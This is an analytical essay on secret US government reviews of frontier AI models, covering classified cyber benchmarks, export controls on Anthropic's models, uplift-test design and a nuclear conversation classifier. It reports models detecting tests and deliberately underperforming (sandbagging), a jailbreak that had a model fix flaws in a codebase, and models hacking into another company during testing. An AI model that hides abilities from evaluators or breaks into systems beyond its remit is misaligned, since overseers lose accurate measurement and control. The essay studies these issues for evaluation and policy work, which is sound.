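A cyber benchmark is a set of hacking tasks that a computer can usually grade. In the simplest tasks, the model has to find a flaw in a piece of software. In harder ones, it has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. In the hardest, it starts from one infected laptop on a simulated company network and has to reach another machine, such as the payroll server. Testers can hide a random string of characters on the target and count the task as solved if the model returns it.

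A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model breaks into a given system on 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker who can automate the attempts may need only one success, though a watchful defender might notice the failures. A threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools and the amount of human help. Otherwise, two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

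The NSA has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that detailed offensive benchmarks could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Publishing tasks built on real, unpatched flaws would be worse, because it would reveal the flaws too. A task modelled on a foreign network or a foreign agency's methods could also reveal what the NSA knows about them.

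The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. If it were public, a company might tune its model to score just below it, and a foreign government might learn which abilities worry the NSA. But a company can't aim very precisely at a test it has never seen. The NSA could keep every task secret and still publish a general description of the threshold, for example that a model is covered if it can take over a well-defended company network without human help. Developers could then plan their releases, and outsiders could at least debate whether the threshold was in the right place.

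### From the order to the August framework

The government began controlling releases before it had a framework. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. On June 26 officials let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9, and later that month Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

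The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, adds that the three companies asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

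The next day officials presented the framework to a larger group. The group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The preview largely excluded developers of open-source models, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

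The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to the world merely because it was unclassified. What outsiders know about the contents comes mostly from people who were briefed. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, gave the fullest account for the Wall Street Journal:

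- The framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks.
- It exempts open-weight models.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably have to deal with it, while Elon Musk's SpaceX and Meta might not.
- Companies and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and Defense One also reported the exemption, so it is fairly well established even though the text is secret. The choice of partners is much less clear. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unsettled whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

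Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wanted access to "all the models". That goes well beyond the order, which provides for government access only to covered models, probably partly because the NSA also wants to use models for its own work. Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or say whether anyone had yet given the NSA an unreleased model under the framework.

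It is also unclear which part of the NSA does the testing. In 2024 Biden assigned the classified cyber tests to the agency's AI Security Center, which is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The centre's published mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. That is a different job from testing commercial models, though the staff may well do both.

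On December 6, VandeHei (2026) published the most revealing account so far, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, in Axios. He reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or explain what legal power officials had used. Some of the cases may be the ones from June. If others are new, officials are stopping releases under a programme that Trump described as voluntary.

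No public source appears to name a model that the NSA's director has designated or a company that has formally joined the programme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are talking to the NSA, but that doesn't show that their models have gone through the steps in section 3.

### Whether a developer can refuse

On the day Trump signed the order, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only half of it was voluntary. In a post that Breaking Defense quoted, he wrote that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline to have their models labeled as covered. The NSA decides which models are covered, using a benchmark that the developer can't see or contest.

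He is right about the text, but the NSA would struggle to label an unreleased model without the developer's help because it can't benchmark a model it doesn't have. A developer that refused to take part could probably avoid the label until release, when the NSA could test the model like any other customer.

Defenders of the order can also reply that the label has no legal force. As Just Security argued, the administration could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without a statute, and the order invokes none. Courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked one.

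Even so, the government can stop a release through export controls, which took two models off the market in June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. That think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation on the right, had reached much the same view by June 26. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement "soft compliance" in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In her view, a company has no real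 room to refuse once the White House has decided that its model is a security risk.

The critics are more convincing about the pressure on developers than about the label. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic seven weeks before the deadline for the benchmark and threshold, so officials did not need a designation to act. A clear threshold might even protect developers, since a company whose model fell below it could point to the result when officials asked for a delay. A secret threshold gives them little protection, because the company may not know its score and can't cite it in public.

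The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer has no published way to request a review if it thinks the NSA made a mistake, such as counting a task that the model solved through a fault in the test. Five Democratic senators asked in August what appeal process there would be, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed bringing in outside assessors. Even without an appeal process or outside assessors, the NSA could show each developer its own results and rerun disputed tests. The order already allows this, and it would reveal very little to anyone else.

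### What a cyber threshold for closed models leaves out

A second objection is that the order covers only one kind of danger in one kind of model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that there could be gaps in coverage if the criteria are narrow, developers decline to take part, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The order would not cover a model that gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking. Limiting the NSA to cyber risk is reasonable, since its expertise is in codes and computer networks rather than biology. Models that are very good at long hacking tasks also tend to be good at other things, so the threshold will probably catch many of the general models that most need biological testing, but it will miss specialised biological models. The larger problem is that the government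 has no equivalent process for the other fields. The NNSA and the Commerce Department's centre can test for those risks if a developer agrees, but there is no designation and no agreed period of access before release.

The benchmark may also miss some cyber risks. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated network might easily have missed this progress. Officials learned of it because the companies told them, which is a good argument for keeping the relationship friendly and perhaps the best defence of a voluntary system.

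Another gap is that a review tied to release comes too late to prevent incidents before then. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents, all during testing. The order lets developers approach the government about models still under development, but they decide when to do so.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. A company that finds a problem in a closed model after release can switch it off. A review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

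Supporters of open models argue that openness helps defenders, who can run and adapt the models themselves, and keeps a few companies with closed models from dominating the market. They also worry that restrictions on American open models would push users towards Chinese ones. These are reasonable arguments against banning open models or delaying them for months, but the period requested under the framework is 30 days at most, and developers can refuse.

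A better reply is that testing closed models gives early warning. If they stay ahead of open models, the NSA can learn from them what open models will later be able to do, and defenders can use the time to patch their systems. This only works if the agency passes the warning on. It also depends on whether the threshold is fixed. If it is a fixed level of ability, open models will eventually reach it, and the NSA will know roughly what that means. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best available, the threshold will rise with every new release, and a model that would have alarmed officials in June 2026 could count as ordinary a year later while being just as useful to a criminal.

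The exemption may be narrower than it sounds. The order directs officials to assess "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed. The NSA could therefore still run its benchmark on an open model after release without asking permission, and its director could designate the model, but by then only defenders could act on the result.

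## What a secret test adds to a safety review

A developer usually has results from many open tests by the time it is ready to release a model. A classified test costs more and very few people can check it, so it is worth running only if it reveals something the open tests can't.

### What secrecy makes possible

The most obvious gain from a secret test is a correct answer key. The marking of open tests of dangerous abilities is often doubtful. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could design pieces of DNA that assemble into a virus and get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warned that the automatic scoring might reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't, and it plans to stop using the test. An open test on weapon design would be even harder to mark.

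Testers with access to secrets can also use a more realistic threat model, an account of who might attack, how they would do it and what usually stops them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic partly blamed "information access restrictions" for its limited understanding of the people who might misuse its models. Amazon's researchers also had limited information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses 23 known cases to estimate how often thieves and smugglers of high-threat nuclear material succeed. The material was recovered in 19 of them, which gives a success rate of around 17%. Intelligence agencies may know of more cases, though their records would also leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

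Third, secret questions stay out of training data. Questions from prominent benchmarks often leak into it, either directly or as close paraphrases, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic avoided this without official secrecy when it tested Mythos 5.1 on unpublished biological sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic was highly confident the model had never seen them.

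An unseen test is also a good way to check whether a safety fix worked. After finding that its model helped people plan radiological attacks, Amazon trained the model on material aimed at those weaknesses and updated its filters. It then retested the model under the same framework, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A test Amazon had never seen would better show whether the danger was gone or the model had only learned to do well on the first test.

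Finally, cleared experts may notice errors that other people miss. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans. In weapon design, most of the people who could catch them have clearances. An outsider might be alarmed by a confident answer that a weapons scientist would recognise as useless, or dismiss a correct answer because it seems odd.

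### What secrecy costs

Nobody outside the government can repeat a classified test, and details of the set-up can greatly change a score. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard version. A second cleared laboratory could repeat a test, but there is no public sign that any has.

The small number of cleared testers is a problem because experts disagree. When chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. A secret test with only one or two chemists could easily have produced either result, depending on who was chosen.

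Secrecy also prevents outsiders from criticising a test's method. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with PhDs used a model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus. Those using Opus 4.6 made slightly more critical errors than those using the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that the newer model was less helpful. But Anthropic also disclosed that the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so readers can see that the shorter time might explain the difference. A short summary of a classified test might well leave out such a detail.

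Anterola, Ball and colleagues found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that companies define dangerous ability so differently that outsiders struggle to compare them or check whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. An agency that asked every company's model the same secret questions could make a fairer comparison than any publicly available. But if it gives each company only its own results, nobody outside the agency will learn which models are the most dangerous.

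### What a sound uplift test needs

A test of uplift has to measure what people can do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the third score divided by the first. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 50% succeed with it, the ratio is 5. The model-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or just copied the model's answers.

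The groups also need to be large enough. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By the standard formula, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 32 people in each group if the rise is from 10% to 50%, and about 470 if it is from 1% to 5%.

Secrecy makes this requirement very hard to meet. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to its study and got 527 usable participants, most of whom had a little relevant education. A weapons laboratory could not easily find hundreds of people who have clearances but know almost nothing about weapons. It could use people without clearances if only the graders needed to see classified information. But Restricted Data is classified as soon as it exists, so a participant who worked out part of a real weapon design might be holding classified information illegally. Amazon's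 study avoided this problem because participants in its nuclear task planned how to acquire and smuggle material on a budget of $75,000, not how to design a weapon.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team reports rarely include a baseline. Public accounts of the NNSA's work mention red-teaming but no comparison group. The agency's experts know which steps caused earlier weapons programmes to fail, and this can partly make up for the lack of a comparison group, but they are still judging uplift rather than measuring it.

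The second requirement is a threshold set in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. In Amazon's study, for example, Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand that the model gave "material uplift" only if it raised the graders' scores by at least 10% of the scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This had to hold both for people who wrote plans from scratch with the model and for people who used it to improve plans they had already written. The 67 experts who graded the plans did not know which ones the model had helped with. Only the radiological plans met the standard.

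That is a strict standard for raising an alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that strict statistical corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also say researchers who find no significant effect should test whether any effect is small enough to ignore. The finding of no material uplift for nuclear smuggling is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

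Testers can set a threshold before a secret test, but outsiders can't check that they kept to it. In the virus trial, Anthropic originally said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change didn't affect the result. Readers can tell this only because Anthropic published both thresholds.

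For sensitive studies, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register of test plans and have independent reviewers look at the methods before testing starts. An agency could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, a short code computed from the file. If the agency first added random text to the file, the code would reveal nothing about the contents, but a cleared auditor could later use it to confirm that nobody had changed the plan.

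The third requirement is that testers try hard to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic says this is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced language model researchers. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards sometimes refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Secrecy makes the work harder because a cleared team usually has fewer people and tools.

Secrecy probably harms the baseline more than it harms the other two requirements. Better tools and staff could fix much of the trouble with drawing out a model's abilities, and an auditor could check the threshold, but neither would supply the hundreds of suitable participants the baseline needs.

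### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do worse on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%, with Opus 4.6 at the top.

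Classified questions would be new to the model, so it couldn't recognise them from a public benchmark. But a long series of weapons questions on a computer with no internet connection probably looks like a test anyway.

It is unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. After experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argued that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested. That assessment concerned how the model tends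 to behave. A test of weapons knowledge is probably less vulnerable, because the model would have to hide its knowledge across many questions.

Testers in a cleared facility have some good ways to check whether a model behaves differently when tested. Li and colleagues' method needs only ordinary access to a model, so testers could run it alongside the classified questions and report both results. If they hold the weights, they can also examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a simple statistical probe that could use this activity to partly separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models. In other work, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then altered its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. This technique might show testers what a model does when it doesn't think it is being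 tested.

### How much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model gives serious uplift. A test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless models it clears) affect how much its result should change that estimate. Nobody has published these figures for a real classified test, so this example uses invented values of 70% for both on a proxy test and 90% for both on a classified test.

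In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The proxy test clears 30 of the dangerous models and 630 of the 900 harmless ones, so a model that passes has a 30 in 660 chance of being dangerous, or about 4.5%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the classified test then clears 3 of those 30 dangerous models and 567 of those 630 harmless ones. The chance that a model that passes both tests is dangerous is 3 in 570, or about 0.5%.

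| | Dangerous models left | Harmless models left | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clean on the proxy test | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| Clean on both, with independent errors | 3 | 567 | 0.5% |
| Clean on both, where the proxy test also misses every dangerous model that the classified test misses | 10 | 567 | 1.7% |
| Clean on both, where 20 dangerous models hide their ability from both tests | about 22 | 567 | 3.8% |

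The last two rows show how shared errors shrink the gain. The classified test misses 10 of the 100 dangerous models. If the proxy test misses the same 10, they all pass both tests, and the chance that a model passing both is dangerous is more than three times as high as with independent errors. The classified test alone would have brought the chance down to about 1.2%, so the clean proxy result adds no reassurance.

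In the last row, 20 of the dangerous models recognise both tests and hide what they can do, while the tests work as before on the other 80. The classified test's real sensitivity is then only 72%, even if its designers believe it is higher. The same would happen if both teams used the same weak prompts or shared a mistaken idea of which steps attackers find difficult. A classified test therefore adds the most when a different team runs it, with its own methods and threat model.

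A flag from the classified test wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Of the 660 models that passed the proxy test, the classified test would flag 27 that are dangerous and 63 that are harmless. A flagged model would therefore have a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is a good reason to delay its release and investigate, but weak grounds for publicly calling it a weapons risk.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who accepts the sceptics' case on nuclear risk might start at 1%. A clean proxy test would then lower that to about 0.4%, and the classified test could lower it only slightly further.

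### Using a secret test to calibrate an open one

An agency can't run a classified test on every version of every model. But it could use one to find out how far an open test can be trusted, and let other people run the open test:

1. The agency runs the classified test and the proxy test on the same models, preferably with reduced safeguards.
2. It works out which proxy questions best predict the classified scores.
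3. It checks the prediction on models it hasn't used so far.
4. It gives developers the proxy test and a cut-off score. Any model above the cut-off should have the classified test.
5. It repeats the comparison on some new models, in case the relationship has changed.

The agency should set a low cut-off on the proxy test because a false alarm leads only to an extra classified test, while a model that the proxy test misses may never get one.

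One difficulty is that there are few frontier models. *PACE* (2026) describes a cheap substitute for expensive tests of AI agents, calibrated on 14 models. It warns that 14 is few for the number of factors involved, and that developers could train a model to do well on the proxy questions once they are public. It suggests keeping the questions private or changing them regularly. A secure enclave might also help, since a developer could run a private test in one without seeing the questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that in the 2024 enclave trial by Anthropic and the British institute, the test took less than two hours once the model and data were in place.

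A more serious difficulty is that better models tend to do better at almost everything. A chemistry exam might predict classified weapons scores across old and new models because newer models are better at both, but it could still fail to identify a model that is unusually good at weapon design. The agency would have to check that the exam also predicts classified scores among models of similar general ability.

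Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in scores on similar tasks before anyone relies on it for other tasks. That threshold may be enough for choosing which models to test next, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Apparently no one has published a case where a classified test of a model's capabilities was used to calibrate an unclassified one. The closest case is the unclassified filter for nuclear conversations that Anthropic and the NNSA built, which people with classified knowledge checked. Anthropic reported that, on artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

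These figures imply that only about a quarter of the 300 or so prompts were harmless. The filter made no mistakes on those roughly 80 prompts, but its true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4%. Since almost all real nuclear conversations are innocent, even a 1% rate could mean that the filter flags more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. In use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second step, which looked at several conversations together, to recognise them as harmless.

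The exercise shows that an agency can check an open tool without revealing classified information. But the filter only has to detect a dangerous subject, while a proxy test of ability would have to predict whether a model's answers are right, which is much harder to check without revealing classified information.

### The place of secret evidence in a safety case

A developer can argue that its model is safe enough because the model lacks a dangerous ability, because safeguards stop people from using that ability, or because an attacker would still lack something else they need, such as nuclear material. A classified test of a model with reduced safeguards addresses the first argument. To support the second, testers have to attack the version that the public will use.

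The test gives much stronger support to a claim of danger than to a claim of safety. A model that produces a correct and important step in a weapon design has shown that it can do so, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a model can't do something.

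A review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how much of a safety argument can stay public. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes the review, which six people worked on for about a day a week over three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or explained whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. It was also unclear which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model.

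In a safety case about weapons, a developer could publish the exact claim, the model version, the intended users and the date when the case expires, and keep only the test evidence classified. Outsiders could then still challenge the reasoning. For example, DeepMind had assumed that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update that involved no stealth crashed 8.5 million computers.

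Outsiders would find it harder to judge how strongly the secret evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to assess this for DeepMind's tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In the invented example above, a clean classified result is nine times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, while a clean proxy result is only 2.3 times as likely. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that the proxy tests gave only weak support for DeepMind's stronger claims. Somebody with a clearance would have to make the same judgement about a secret test and say openly how confident they were. Reviewers without a clearance would have the further problem of deciding what they could conclude from a summary of the test.

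A classified test also can't support some claims, however good it is. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. A test of ability helps mainly to estimate the chance of success. Intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts, but they would have to supply that separately. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the public evidence too thin to set any numerical threshold, so secret evidence could be especially useful there.

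Reviewers' estimate of the risk depends on how the developer releases the model. The same test result justifies less confidence for an open-weight model than for one that stays on the developer's servers. A clean result on a nuclear test can't show that the model is safe in biology, that its safeguards work, or that the next version will be equally harmless. It also can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in exchange for the benefits.

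## How findings reach developers

After a classified test, a company may have to fix a weakness that its engineers aren't allowed to know about. If cleared testers find that a model gives correct help with one difficult step in making weapon material, the company could remove related texts from the training data, train the model to refuse, or add a filter that blocks such conversations. But someone has to describe what to remove or block. If the description is vague, the company has to block a much wider area to be sure of covering the secret step, and nuclear engineering students and reactor operators would lose a good deal of legitimate help.

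### What an agency can tell a company

An agency can pass on the most detail by briefing a developer's employees who have security clearances, and OpenAI has some. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that cleared OpenAI researchers would review proposed uses of its models in nuclear security. OpenAI has also promised cleared engineers to help the government use its systems. These employees support the government's own use of AI, but they could also receive test findings if an official decided they needed to know them.

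A briefed employee still can't explain the finding to colleagues. They might ask the training team, without giving a reason, to drop certain documents, but the request itself could reveal the secret. Clearances also normally go only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

At the other extreme, the agency can give only a verdict, such as "this model needs stronger safeguards". This reveals very little, but the company has to guess what went wrong, try a fix and ask for another test. Repeated guessing makes the verdict less reliable. If a test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and its misses are independent, a company that submits ten useless fixes has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring each fix to pass two separate tests would cut that to about 10%.

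General feedback, like the "high-level metrics and guidance" that the NNSA gives Anthropic, falls between a briefing and a verdict. It can show whether a new version is better or worse than the last one, and perhaps which broad subjects need work. A common scale of severity would make it more useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed one for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

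- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It isn't meant for classified findings, but an agency could give a company the four scores for a secret jailbreak without describing the method.

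The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear weapons might be dangerous. Such a list describes what users ask about, so it doesn't have to reveal which of the model's answers were right. Anthropic has not said what level of secrecy applied to the list, but controlled unclassified information seems most likely, since the company used the list to build part of a commercial service.

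### The nuclear conversation classifier

Anthropic used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations, which it announced in August 2025. The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic developed it with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

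Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a first version of the classifier. It was tested repeatedly on artificial prompts that Anthropic based on the NNSA's examples. After each test, NNSA experts checked the labels and Anthropic adjusted the classifier. The experts could point out a wrong label without explaining the physics behind it.

Even a corrected label reveals to the company that a subject is more or less sensitive than it looked. The NNSA presumably kept the most revealing cases out of its examples. If so, the classifier may be weakest on the subjects the agency most wants to protect.

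### What about 300 prompts can show

Anthropic published its test results (94.8% of harmful prompts caught, no false alarms, 96.2% of labels correct) as percentages rather than counts, but the total of more than 300 prompts that FedScoop reported is enough to work out a rough split. The classifier got 3.8% of all prompts wrong and 5.2% of the harmful ones. Every mistake was on a harmful prompt, so harmful prompts made up 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the set. For a set slightly larger than 300, these counts fit best:

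| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | about 219 | about 12 | about 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | about 85 | about 85 |

The true rate of false alarms can be above zero even when a test finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. The true rate could therefore be as high as 2% with 150 harmless prompts, or about 3.5% with 85.

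That range matters because most people who discuss nuclear subjects mean no harm. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 nuclear conversations, 100 of them dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, it would also flag about 3,500 harmless conversations, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, about half would be correct. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. The company took its result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate education, medicine or research, but 85 prompts are too few to show that.

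The detection rate was measured on more prompts, and the true figure is probably between 91% and 97%. But all these ranges are valid only if the test prompts resemble real conversations and Anthropic hadn't already used them to improve the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used artificial prompts for both training and testing. If some prompts were used for both, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones than it did in the test.

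### Live use and other developers

Anthropic first ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic as an experimental safeguard. It raised false alarms over news from the Middle East, but it also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This is a fair sign that the classifier works outside the test set, although a spy would presumably try harder to disguise their intent. Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those flags were correct, so it's hard to check the company's view that it performed well.

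Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. No other developer appears to have announced doing so, though some may be using something similar without saying so. In January 2026 the Forum mentioned classifiers only as one possible safeguard. Implementing the approach seems harder than the spokesperson suggested, because a company would need the NNSA's examples and its experts' time, and would have to keep the classifier up to date.

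The approach would also be hard to extend to attacks on nuclear sites. The Forum points out that knowledge that is harmful in isolation is difficult to identify in this field, because much of the danger comes from getting past physical barriers and computer security. Someone planning a theft could ask a model about fences, cameras and shift changes without mentioning anything nuclear.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

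The NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier together. In June 2026, Anthropic had to respond after another part of the government had already decided to restrict the company's newest models.

The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cyber work. The American government, UK AISI and several private organisations helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald.

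On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

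The letter contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its legal basis was a rule on military intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

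Anthropic had to infer the reason for the order. Officials had told it, only verbally, about a possible jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had also seen a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It replied the same day that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

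The report came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing it with Amazon and the government. Its later account said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic may have responded publicly on June 12 without having seen that part of the evidence.

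Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a method that worked on an easy task might soon work on a harder one. But they don't seem to have published their evidence, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down.

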